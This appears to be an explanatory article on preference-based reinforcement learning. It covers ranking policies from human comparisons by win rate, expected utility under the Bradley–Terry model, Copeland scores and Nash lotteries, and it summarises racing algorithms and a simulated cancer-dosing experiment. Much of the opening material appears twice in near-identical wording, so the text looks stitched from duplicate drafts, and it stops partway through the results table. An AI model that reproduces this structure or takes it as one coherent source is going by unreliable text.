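# Ranking policies from human comparisons: learned utility models and direct comparison

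## From comparing behaviour to ranking policies

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from judgements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does, and this rule is often hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a cancer treatment in which the designer wants to avoid the patient's death above all else. An infinitely negative reward for death breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. Comparisons avoid this problem because a doctor who cannot assign a number to a death can still judge which of two courses of treatment went better. Developers of large language models rely on the same ability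 in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they ask people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer and then train the model on those preferences.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that determines what an agent does in each situation. A robot's controller is a policy, and a language model is a policy over responses. A trajectory is a record of one run of a policy. It consists of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took or, for a language model, one response to a prompt. A comparison is a person's judgement that one trajectory is better than another. A single policy can produce many trajectories, because it may choose actions at random and because the same action may have different effects on different occasions.

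People compare trajectories, but a developer has to choose between policies. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz say the key step of the learning problem is to "lift" preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies. There are several ways to do this, and Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues pointed out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that there is no definite answer to which policy is better until one of them is chosen. Wirth and Fürnkranz sort the possible lifts into two groups. Relational approaches rank policies by how their trajectories fare against each other, without giving each policy a number of its own, while value-based approaches assign each policy a number and rank by it.

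A person who compares two trajectories may prefer one, find them equally good, or find them incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks the tumour more and the other leaves the patient less sick. If some pairs are incomparable, the trajectories form only a partial order, and there may be no single best one, only a set of trajectories that no other trajectory beats. People also make mistakes, so Wirth and colleagues treat each comparison as a random event and write ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) for the probability that the expert picks trajectory τ₁ over τ₂. Both trajectories should begin in the same situation, because otherwise the preference may reflect where the trajectories started rather than how good the behaviour was. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this problem. Developers of language models avoid it by showing people two responses to the same prompt.

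### Lifts that use no numbers

Write A and B for two policies, τ_A and τ_B for a trajectory drawn from each, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". The most cautious lift is dominance:

A ranks above B if τ_A ≽ τ_B for every τ_A that A can produce and every τ_B that B can produce.

Policy A dominates policy B if A's worst run is at least as good as B's best. When both the policies and the world are deterministic, each policy produces exactly one trajectory from a given start, and Wirth and Fürnkranz regard dominance as the most natural choice. Dominance is nearly useless for random policies. If every policy gives every action some chance, every policy can produce every trajectory, and none dominates any other. For example, a language model that samples freely from its whole vocabulary could in principle produce any response, so dominance would never separate two such models.

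Stochastic dominance asks for less:

A ranks above B if Pr(τ_A ≽ τ) ≥ Pr(τ_B ≽ τ) for every trajectory τ.

Policy A stochastically dominates policy B if, for any trajectory chosen as a standard, A is at least as likely as B to meet it. Wirth and Fürnkranz credit the suggestion to use this criterion to Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted a framework that requires only a partial order between policies. Expected reward imposes a total order, which ranks every pair of policies. Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked, because one policy is more likely to meet a high standard and the other is more likely to meet a modest one.

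A third lift, probabilistic dominance, drops the demand that A do well against every standard and asks only how the two policies do against each other:

A ranks above B if Pr(τ_A ≽ τ_B) ≥ Pr(τ_B ≽ τ_A).

In practice, researchers compare policies by win rate, the probability that people prefer a trajectory from one policy to a trajectory from the other. Wirth and colleagues write it as the average of ρ(τ_A ≻ τ_B) over random draws of the two trajectories. It is easy to estimate by running both policies N times, showing people the N pairs, and dividing the number of pairs A won by N, with each tie counted as half a win. A beats B when its win rate is above one half. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same quantity for language models. They draw a prompt, draw a response from each model, and average the probability that a randomly chosen person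 prefers the first response.

Unlike the two stricter lifts, the win rate can compare any two policies, though the result is sometimes a tie. A serious defect is that the results can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Attaching a number to a policy

The value-based lift starts from a utility function U that gives every trajectory a number. The value of a policy is the average utility of its trajectories, with each trajectory weighted by how often the policy produces it:

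U(A) = E[U(τ_A)].

This is expected utility, and it can never produce a cycle, because numbers are ordered. The hard part is finding U. Wirth and colleagues note that a suitable utility function always exists if no pair of trajectories is incomparable (strictly, the preferences must also be transitive, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). But a utility that only preserves the order of the trajectories is not enough. If the numbers 0, 7 and 10 put three trajectories in the right order, so do 0, 7 and 1,000, yet switching from one set to the other can change which of two policies has the higher average. Computing an average therefore requires knowing the spacing between trajectories as well as their order.

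The usual source of that spacing is the Bradley–Terry model. It is an assumption about how often people choose one item over another:

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If two trajectories have equal utility, people split evenly. A gap of 1 in utility means that 73% of judgements favour the better trajectory, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 5 means more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change these percentages. The more often people disagree about a pair of trajectories, the closer their utilities must be. Fitting a utility model means finding the utilities that make the collected comparisons most probable. Munos and colleagues liken the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. In work on language models, the fitted function is called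 a reward model.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is restrictive because it makes odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people favour response y₂ over y₃ by 9 to 2, and y₃ over y₁ by 2 to 1, then they must favour y₂ over y₁ by 9 to 1, even if nobody has compared that pair. Preferences between single trajectories therefore cannot form a cycle. The curve also flattens at both ends, so once nearly everyone agrees about a pair, further comparisons of it do little to show whether the gap is 5 or 50. The data therefore determine the largest gaps least precisely, including those between disasters and much better trajectories, unless trajectories of intermediate quality bridge them.

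Anyone who optimises a policy against a fitted utility will also meet the KL divergence. It measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training:

KL(A, R) = E[log(Pr_A(τ) / Pr_R(τ))], averaged over trajectories τ drawn from A.

If A and the reference R behave identically, the KL divergence is zero. If A always gives an answer that R gives once in a hundred tries, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6. For an answer that R gives once in a million tries, it is about 13.8. The divergence does not measure quality. Munos and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from a policy's payoff during training, so the policy moves away from the reference only where the gain in preference outweighs the penalty.

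### Two lifts, two winners

Suppose policy A scores 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, policy B always scores 7, and people always prefer the higher score.

| Lift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A's 10 is better than 7, but its 0 is worse | no ranking |
| Stochastic dominance | chance of at least 7: A 0.6, B 1; chance of at least 10: A 0.6, B 0 | no ranking |
| Win rate | A has the better trajectory in 60% of comparisons | A above B |
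| Expected utility | 0.6 × 10 = 6 for A, against 7 for B | B above A |

The win rate depends on how often A comes out ahead, and expected utility depends on how far. A is often a little better and sometimes much worse, so the two measures rank the policies differently even though nobody has made a mistake, and more data would not help. Such conflicts cannot arise if all trajectories lie on one scale from worst to best and one policy stochastically dominates the other, because the dominant policy is then at least as good by both measures. Many well-behaved distributions also avoid them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their method on synthetic scores drawn from normal distributions, among others, and showed that in the normal case the option with the higher mean also has the higher win rate, because the bell curve is symmetric. Conflicts are mainly a concern for policies with skewed outcomes.

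Raising A's good score from 10 to 100 raises its expected utility from 6 to 60, and lowering its bad score from 0 to −1,000 instead reduces its expected utility to −394, but its win rate stays at 60% in both cases. In the cancer example, a therapy that does slightly better than its rival for six patients in ten but kills the other four would win 60% of comparisons, even if the rival keeps everyone alive. The relational approach doesn't require the designer to assign a utility to death, but the win rate then counts each death as one lost comparison. I think this is the best reason not to use the win rate alone where some outcomes are catastrophic.

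## From comparing behaviour to ranking policies

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does, and this rule is often hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a cancer treatment in which the designer wants to avoid the patient's death above all else. An infinitely negative reward for death breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite penalty, and any finite penalty is arbitrary. Comparisons avoid this problem because a doctor who cannot assign a number to a death can still look at two courses of treatment and say which went better. Developers of large language models rely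 on the same ability in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they ask people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer and then train the model on those choices.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing what an agent does in each situation. A robot's controller is a policy, and so is a language model, which chooses responses to prompts. A trajectory is a record of one run of a policy, consisting of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. For a language model, a trajectory is one response to a prompt. A comparison is a person's judgement that one trajectory is better than another. A single policy can produce many trajectories, because it may choose at random and because the same action may have different effects at different times.

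People compare trajectories, but a developer has to choose between policies. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz write that the key step of the learning problem is to "lift" preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies. There is more than one way to do this, and Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues pointed out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that there is no definite answer to which policy is better until someone chooses one. Wirth and Fürnkranz sort the methods into two groups. Relational approaches rank policies by how their trajectories fare against each other, without giving each policy its own number, while value-based approaches give each policy a number and rank by it.

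A person comparing two trajectories may prefer one, find them equally good, or find them incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks the tumour more and the other leaves the patient less sick. If some pairs are incomparable, the trajectories form only a partial order, and there may be no single best trajectory, only a set that no other trajectory beats. People also make mistakes, so Wirth and colleagues treat each comparison as a random event and write ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) for the probability that the expert picks trajectory τ₁ over τ₂. Both trajectories should begin in the same situation, because otherwise the person may prefer one only for its more favourable start. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starts. Developers of language models avoid the problem by showing people two responses to the same prompt.

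### Lifts that use no numbers

Write A and B for two policies, τ_A and τ_B for a trajectory drawn from each, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". The most cautious lift is dominance:

A ranks above B if τ_A ≽ τ_B for every τ_A that A can produce and every τ_B that B can produce.

Policy A dominates policy B if A's worst run is at least as good as B's best. When both the policies and the world are deterministic, each policy produces exactly one trajectory from a given start, and Wirth and Fürnkranz regard dominance as the most natural choice. Dominance is nearly useless for random policies. If every policy gives every action some chance, every policy can produce every trajectory, so none dominates any other. For example, a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary could in principle produce any response, so dominance would never rank one such model above another.

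Stochastic dominance asks for less:

A ranks above B if Pr(τ_A ≽ τ) ≥ Pr(τ_B ≽ τ) for every trajectory τ.

Under stochastic dominance, policy A ranks above policy B only if, for any trajectory chosen as a standard, A is at least as likely as B to meet it. Wirth and Fürnkranz credit the suggestion to Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The 2012 group wanted a framework that requires only a partial order between policies. Expected reward imposes a total order, which ranks every pair of policies. Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked, because one policy is more likely to reach a high standard and the other is more likely to reach a modest one.

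Probabilistic dominance drops the demand that A do well against every standard and asks only how the two policies do against each other:

A ranks above B if Pr(τ_A ≽ τ_B) ≥ Pr(τ_B ≽ τ_A).

In practice people work with the win rate, the probability that a person prefers a trajectory of one policy to a trajectory of the other. Wirth and colleagues write it as the average of ρ(τ_A ≻ τ_B) over random draws of the two trajectories. It is easy to estimate by running both policies N times, showing people the N pairs, and computing the fraction that A wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A beats B when its win rate is above one half. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same quantity for language models. They draw a prompt and a response from each model, then average the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response.

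Unlike the two stricter lifts, the win rate can be used to compare any two policies, though the result is sometimes a tie. Its serious defect is that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### Attaching a number to a policy

The value-based lift starts from a utility function U that gives every trajectory a number. The value of a policy is the average utility of its trajectories, with each trajectory weighted by how often the policy produces it:

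U(A) = E[U(τ_A)].

This is expected utility, and it can never produce a cycle, since numbers are ordered. The difficulty is finding U. Wirth and colleagues note that a suitable utility function always exists if no pair of trajectories is incomparable (strictly, the preferences must also be transitive, so that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). But computing an average requires knowing the spacing between trajectories as well as their order. The utilities 0, 7 and 10 put three trajectories in the same order as 0, 7 and 1,000 do, yet the two sets can rank two policies differently when averaged.

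The usual source of that spacing is the Bradley–Terry model. It is an assumption about how often people choose one item over another:

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If two trajectories have equal utility, judgements split evenly. A gap of 1 in utility means that 73% of judgements favour the better trajectory, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 5 means more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing. The more often people disagree about a pair, the closer the two utilities must be. Fitting a utility model means finding the utilities that make the observed comparisons most probable. Munos and colleagues compare the fitted utilities to the Elo ratings of chess players. In work on language models, the fitted function is called a reward model.

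Under Bradley–Terry, some preferences determine others, because odds multiply along a chain. If people favour response y₂ over y₃ by 9 to 2, and y₃ over y₁ by 2 to 1, then they must favour y₂ over y₁ by 9 to 1. Preferences between single trajectories therefore cannot run in a circle. The curve also flattens at both ends, so once nearly everyone agrees about a pair, further comparisons of that pair do little to show whether the gap is 5 or 50. The data therefore give the least precise estimates of the largest gaps, such as the gap between a disastrous trajectory and a good one, unless they also include comparisons with trajectories of middling quality.

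Anyone who optimises a policy against a fitted utility will also meet the KL divergence. It measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training:

KL(A, R) = E[log(Pr_A(τ) / Pr_R(τ))], averaged over trajectories τ drawn from A.

If A and the reference R behave identically, the KL divergence between them is zero. If A always gives an answer that R gives once in a hundred tries, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6, and if R gives that answer once in a million tries, it is about 13.8. The divergence does not measure quality. Munos and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from a policy's payoff during training, so that the policy moves away from the reference only where the gain in preference outweighs the penalty.

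### Two lifts, two winners

Suppose policy A scores 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, policy B always scores 7, and people always prefer the higher score.

| Lift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A's 10 is better than 7, but its 0 is worse | no ranking |
| Stochastic dominance | chance of at least 7: A 0.6, B 1; chance of at least 10: A 0.6, B 0 | no ranking |
| Win rate | A has the better trajectory in 60% of comparisons | A above B |
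| Expected utility | 0.6 × 10 = 6 for A, against 7 for B | B above A |

Win rate and expected utility disagree here because win rate depends on how often A comes out ahead and expected utility depends on how far, and A is often a little better but sometimes much worse. The disagreement is not a mistake, and more data would not remove it. It cannot arise when all trajectories lie on one scale from worst to best and one policy stochastically dominates the other, because the dominant policy is then at least as good on both measures. Disagreement is more of a concern when a policy's outcomes are skewed. With normal distributions, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues used to generate some of the scores in their synthetic tests, symmetry ensures that the option with the higher mean also has the higher win rate.

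The win rate ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If A's good score rises from 10 to 100, its expected utility rises from 6 to 60. If the good score stays at 10 and the bad one falls from 0 to −1,000, its expected utility falls to −394. The win rate stays at 60% throughout. In the cancer example, a therapy that does slightly better than its rival for six patients in ten and kills the other four would win 60% of comparisons against a rival that keeps everybody alive. The relational approach spares the designer from assigning a numerical value to a death, but the win rate then treats each death as one lost comparison. That is a strong reason not to rely on it alone where some outcomes are catastrophic. Expected utility does reflect the size of the loss, but people who only said which trajectory was better never stated that size, so the developer has to get it from the Bradley–Terry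 curve or guess.

The 60% also depends on people always spotting the better trajectory. If they instead err in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, with utilities of 10, 7 and 0, A's win rate falls to 57%. Dividing all three utilities by ten makes the trajectories harder to tell apart and lowers A's win rate to 48%, which puts B ahead by both measures. This happens because the logistic function is almost a straight line for small utility gaps, so averaging the probabilities is nearly equivalent to averaging the gaps. For large gaps the function is almost flat, so widening them further barely changes the win rate.

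The two lifts can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is perfect, as an example from Munos and colleagues shows. In the three-response example above, y₂ beats y₁ at odds of 9 to 1 and y₃ beats y₁ at 2 to 1, so the utilities are 0 for y₁, log 9 ≈ 2.20 for y₂ and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for y₃. If any policy is allowed, both lifts favour always giving y₂. But suppose that a policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. Mixing y₁ and y₂ in that proportion has an expected utility of 0.73, which is more than the 0.69 from always giving y₃. Yet always giving y₃ narrowly beats the mixture, winning 50 comparisons in 99, so the two lifts rank these policies in opposite orders. The restriction is plausible, because a heavy KL penalty for leaving a reference policy that favours y₁ over y₂ by two to one has much the same effect.

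### Policies that beat each other in a circle

The promised cycle needs only three policies and nine numbers. Munos and colleagues adapt it from a classic puzzle about dice. Each policy draws one of three scores with equal probability:

- Policy 1 draws from 2, 4 and 9.
- Policy 2 draws from 1, 6 and 8.
- Policy 3 draws from 3, 5 and 7.

Comparing policy 1 with policy 2 gives nine equally likely pairings. Policy 1 wins five of them, because the 2 and the 4 each beat the 1, and the 9 beats the 1, the 6 and the 8. Policy 2 beats policy 3 with the same probability of 5/9, because the 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and the 8 beats all three of policy 3's numbers. Policy 3 also beats policy 1 with probability 5/9, because the 3 beats the 2, and the 5 and the 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. Whichever policy the developer picks, another one beats it more often than not.

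In this example, people's judgements about single trajectories are consistent, since everyone prefers a higher score to a lower one. The cycle appears only when those judgements are lifted from trajectories to policies. All three policies have an expected utility of 5, but this tie depends on the exact values assigned to the scores. If the 9 were worth 12, policy 1 would lead with a mean of 6, and none of the win rates would change.

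Disagreement between people can also produce cycles. Suppose one person ranks three responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. A group can therefore hold circular preferences even if none of its members does. Munos and colleagues remark that whether a single person ever holds them is an old dispute.

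No utility function can represent such a group. If people compare the three responses equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all of them the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one. If some responses appear more often than others, the fit can be more misleading, because a developer would see a clear favourite where the group has none. Munos and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, the fitted utilities reproduce each response's average win rate against the mix of responses in the data. If y₂ makes up half of that mix and the other two a quarter each, y₁ gets the highest utility, with an average win rate of 54%, because it is often compared with y₂ and usually wins. If y₃ makes up half instead, y₂ gets the highest utility.

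### Choosing a winner anyway

Elections pose the same problem, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow their remedies from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. A Condorcet winner is an option with a win rate of at least one half against every rival. The three policies in the circle have no Condorcet winner, but a Smith set always exists. It is the smallest non-empty group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. The Smith set contains all three policies in the circle, but it would contain only one policy if that policy beat all the others.

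The Copeland score of a policy is the number of other policies that it beats. Ranking by this score can produce ties but never a cycle, and it always puts the Smith set on top. To see why, suppose that s of the K policies belong to the Smith set. Each member beats all K − s outsiders, so its score is at least K − s. An outsider loses to all s members and cannot beat itself, so its score is at most K − s − 1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore make the Copeland ranking the target of their racing algorithm, which keeps comparing policies until it can identify the best ones.

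A drawback of the Copeland score is that it depends on which other policies are being compared. In the circle, each policy has a score of 1. If we add a fourth policy that always scores 4.5, it beats policy 1 two times in three and loses to each of policies 2 and 3 just as often. Policies 2 and 3 now have a score of 2, while policy 1 still has 1. Policy 1 has dropped from a three-way tie to the bottom half of the ranking, although the original three policies behave as before and nobody's preferences have changed. This cannot happen with a fixed utility function, because each policy's value depends only on that policy.

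However, there is always a winner if the developer may choose by lottery. Consider a game in which two players each pick a policy and receive the probability that their own policy wins minus the probability that it loses. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that in any such game with finitely many options, each player has a randomised choice whose expected payoff is at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. By symmetry, that value is zero. Some lottery over the policies therefore has a win rate of at least one half against every policy and every other lottery, which makes it a Condorcet winner. In the circle, this lottery gives each policy a chance of one third. Against policy 1, it wins half the time when it draws policy 1, 4/9 of the time when it draws policy 2 and 5/9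 of the time when it draws policy 3, so its overall win rate is one half.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues credit the finite case to earlier work and extend the result to policies with continuously adjustable parameters, under fairly mild continuity conditions. Their agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run. To guarantee a single winning policy without this random choice, they need a further condition, which they describe as quite strong.

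The lottery in the example is unbeaten, but it doesn't beat any other policy either. Munos and colleagues still think it is the better answer when the public is divided. They imagine three groups of people, nearly equal in size, whose combined preferences form a cycle. Maximising a fitted utility then means giving the same response every time, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches which response that is. The unbeaten lottery gives each response close to a third of the time, and its proportions shift only gradually as the groups grow or shrink. This is an advantage where people differ in taste. It is less attractive where one of the responses is wrong and most raters haven't noticed, because the lottery would still give that response to some users.

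### What each route costs

The two surveys classify some algorithms differently. The 2013 survey uses the two groups described above, while the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues uses three: methods that learn a policy directly from comparisons, methods that learn a preference model, and methods that learn a utility function. The earlier survey lists the algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues, and one by Wirth and Fürnkranz themselves, as value-based methods, but the later survey lists both among the methods that learn a preference model.

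The algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues visits a sample of states and, for each available action, runs several trajectories that begin with that action. Comparisons between these trajectories show which of two actions leads to better results. The algorithm uses them to train a classifier for each pair of actions, which predicts the better one in a given state. It then takes the action that gets the most votes from the classifiers. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz read the classifiers' output as the utility of one action relative to another; the later survey treats it as a learned preference relation. Either label is defensible, because the classifiers make only pairwise judgements but the vote count gives each action a score, much as the Copeland method gives each policy one.

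The new middle category separates the choice of whether to use utilities from the choice of whether to learn a model that generalises. The two are easy to confuse, but a developer can learn such a model without utilities. The pairwise preference model of Munos and colleagues takes two responses to a prompt and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. A developer can use it to estimate the win rate between two policies that no human has compared, and the model can represent a cycle of preferences. Like any fitted model, it can be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data.

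Wirth and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of what each method requires of the expert. A utility function can score new trajectories without further expert feedback, so a developer who has fitted one can evaluate the thousandth policy just by running it. But the utility function is an approximation, and optimising against it may favour trajectories that it wrongly scores highly (overoptimisation). Direct comparison doesn't need a fitted utility function, but preferences about one pair of policies cannot be reused for another, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten candidate policies make 45 pairs, so a complete ranking at 100 comparisons per pair takes 4,500 judgements. Adding an eleventh candidate takes another 1,000.

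## Ranking policies by comparing them directly

The example of ten policies assumed 100 comparisons for every pair. That is more than needed when one policy loses nearly every time, and too few when two policies are almost evenly matched. Busa-Fekete and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts the number of comparisons as the results come in, and used it in a search that keeps proposing new policies.

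### One generation of the search

The proposals come from an evolution strategy, an optimiser that samples candidates, keeps the best and samples again near them. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, had used one to find policies with the help of a numerical reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues kept the evolution strategy and replaced the part that looked at the reward. Each policy is a list of parameters, such as the weights that turn a patient's tumour size and toxicity into a dose. One generation goes like this:

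1. The evolution strategy draws a handful of candidate policies from a normal distribution around its current best guess.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate once, and once more in every later round for as long as it needs more information about that candidate.
3. After each round it updates the estimated win rate of every pair it has not yet settled.
4. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. If the whole interval lies above one half, it records a certain win, and if the whole interval lies below one half, a certain loss.
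5. It selects a candidate once enough rivals can no longer overtake it, and discards a candidate once enough rivals are certainly ahead.
6. It hands the resulting ranking to the evolution strategy, which moves its best guess towards the top candidates and starts the next generation.

Steps 2 to 5, called a race, rank candidates by Copeland score, the number of other candidates each one beats. Suppose there are ten candidates and the search wants to keep five. A candidate with seven certain wins is safely ahead of one with four certain losses, because the second can beat at most five of its nine rivals. Once a candidate is safely ahead of five others, it is in the top five whatever happens in the remaining comparisons.

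The evolution strategy can work without rewards because it uses them only to rank candidates. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel give a common weighting rule in which a candidate's influence on the new best guess depends only on its rank. With three survivors, the best gets 59% of the weight, the second 29% and the third 12%, however much they differ.

To estimate a win rate, the algorithm compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. If policies A and B have each run n times, producing trajectories a₁ … aₙ and b₁ … bₙ, the estimate is

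Ŝ(A, B) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [aᵢ ≻ bⱼ],

where the bracket is 1 if aᵢ is better, ½ if the two are incomparable and 0 if bⱼ is better. The confidence interval is

Ŝ(A, B) ± √( ln(2K²N/δ) / 2n ),

where K is the number of candidates, N is the maximum number of runs per candidate and δ is the accepted probability of a mistake anywhere in the race. The K² and the N are there because the algorithm looks at every pair after every round, and each look is another chance to be fooled by luck. This makes the intervals wide. With ten candidates, a cap of 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, an estimate from 100 runs per policy has a margin of 0.28 on either side, about twice the margin for a single pair checked once. The race could then settle only those pairs in which one policy was winning more than 78% of the time.

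### What the theory guarantees

Busa-Fekete and colleagues state a bound on the number of runs. Let Δ be the smallest distance between one half and a policy's win rate against any of its rivals. The policy then needs at most

n = ln(2K²N/δ) / (4Δ²)

runs, rounded up. If this number is below the cap for every candidate, and no pair is exactly even, the race returns a correct top group with probability at least 1 − δ.

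The guarantee extends to the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. If the Smith set fits into the available places, the race keeps all of it. If it is too big, the race keeps only candidates from it. In particular, the race keeps a candidate that beats all the others, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee is less useful when policies beat each other in a circle. In the earlier example with three policies, each win rate was 5/9 or 4/9, so Δ is 1/18. With the same cap and δ, the formula gives about 1,090 runs for each policy, but these runs only establish that the three have equal Copeland scores. The race then keeps whichever policy its sorting step puts first.

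The theorem also covers only which candidates belong in the top group, not their order, although the evolution strategy gives the first nearly five times the weight of the third. It applies to one generation at a time, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues have no proof that the whole search converges on a good policy. They list this as an open problem.

### The bill for one race

With ten candidates, an error probability of 0.05, a cap of 2,000 runs, and a smallest gap of 0.1 (the closest pairs split 60 to 40), the logarithm in the bound is 15.9 and each policy needs up to 398 runs. If the closest pairs split 55 to 45, the gap is half as large and each policy needs up to four times as many runs.

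| Smallest gap from an even win rate | Runs per policy | Judgements, with 45 pairs judged on separate pairs of runs | Judgements, with every run compared to every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 398 | 17,910 | 7.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1,590 | 71,550 | 114 million |

The last column gives the number of comparisons the estimator requires. A program can handle that many, as in all the experiments of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, but it is far too many for people. Using only n comparisons loses little, because the n² comparisons reuse the same 2n runs. Their results are heavily correlated, and the guaranteed margin is no narrower than the one from n separate comparisons. A developer who depends on human judges would therefore show them only n pairs. The same run of A can be compared with a run of each of the nine other policies, which keeps the number of runs at 3,980, but people still have to make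 17,910 judgements. At a minute each, that is about 300 hours of work for one generation.

These figures are probably too low. After 398 runs, the confidence interval extends 0.14 on either side of the estimate. A policy with a true win rate of 0.6 will usually have an estimate near 0.6, so its interval will still include one half and the race will continue. The margin shrinks to 0.1 only after 795 runs, and allowing for an estimate that falls below the true rate raises the number to 3,179, which is above the cap. In *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) analysed races in which each pair gets its own comparisons. They used the same confidence interval but derived a bound with 2Δ² in the denominator instead of 4Δ², which gives 795 comparisons per pair at a gap of 0.1 and 3,179 at a gap of 0.05. One generation would then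 take about 36,000 or 143,000 judgements. The 4Δ² in the 2014 bound looks like a slip, and the 2014 paper's synthetic experiments also suggest this.

### Racing on preferences against racing on rewards

In those experiments, Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared their race with the Hoeffding race, the value-based version, which keeps a confidence interval around each option's average reward. The task was to pick the best five of ten options, with at most 300 samples per option and δ = 0.05. They varied the difficulty over ten levels and repeated each test 1,000 times.

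In one set of tests, the options produced normally distributed scores. The preference-based race needed clearly fewer samples than the value-based race and was at least as accurate in most cases, even though it ignores the size of every difference. Busa-Fekete and colleagues attribute this to the statistical efficiency of the win-rate estimator. The way they set up the value-based race may also have contributed. Its intervals are proportional to the range of possible rewards, and because a normal distribution has no finite range, they assumed a range of 8, while a win rate always lies between 0 and 1. In any task where rare disasters carry a huge penalty, that penalty would likewise widen the range and slow the value-based race for every candidate, including those that never cause a disaster.

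In the other set, each option scored 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus its own bonus of at most 1. Here the preference-based race needed about the same number of samples regardless of difficulty. When two options have different bonuses, the one with the larger bonus wins if both score 0, if both score 1, or if it alone scores 1. It therefore wins 75% of the time whether its bonus is larger by 0.9 or by 0.001, so the race detects both advantages equally quickly.

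These tests also provide a check on the bound. All gaps are 0.25, so the 2014 formula gives at most 56 samples per option, or 560 in total. The plotted averages for the plain version of the race are above 1,500. With the constant from the 2013 analysis, the total would be about 1,120. One would expect an average above 1,500, since a candidate has to stay in the race until its unluckiest relevant pair is settled.

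Busa-Fekete and colleagues then added refinements from Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, such as allocating less of the error probability to candidates already out of the race. Both races then needed fewer samples, but the value-based race improved more because it stops sampling a candidate as soon as it has selected or discarded it. The preference-based race may have to keep running a settled candidate to compare it with unsettled ones.

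### The medical-treatment experiment

The other experiment tested the complete search on a simulated cancer trial. A policy sets a patient's monthly dose based on the current tumour size and the toxicity of the treatment so far. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both affect the patient's risk of dying. The preference-based methods compared courses of treatment by a rule instead of the usual reward for this simulation, which gives a few points for each good month and −60 for a death. Under the rule, a course that the patient survives is better than one that ends in death, and two courses that end in death are incomparable. If both patients survive, one course is better if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and highest toxicity.

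*Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, a 2013 workshop paper by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, reports the death rates. Each method had 5,000 training runs. The team then tested the resulting policy on 300 virtual patients and repeated the whole process 100 times.

| Method | Deaths, 6-month treatment | Deaths, 12-month treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based evolutionary search | 20.9% | 71.1% |
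| Value-based evolutionary search | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues (preference-based) | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| SARSA, a standard reward-based method | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best constant dose | 31.8% | 76.6% |
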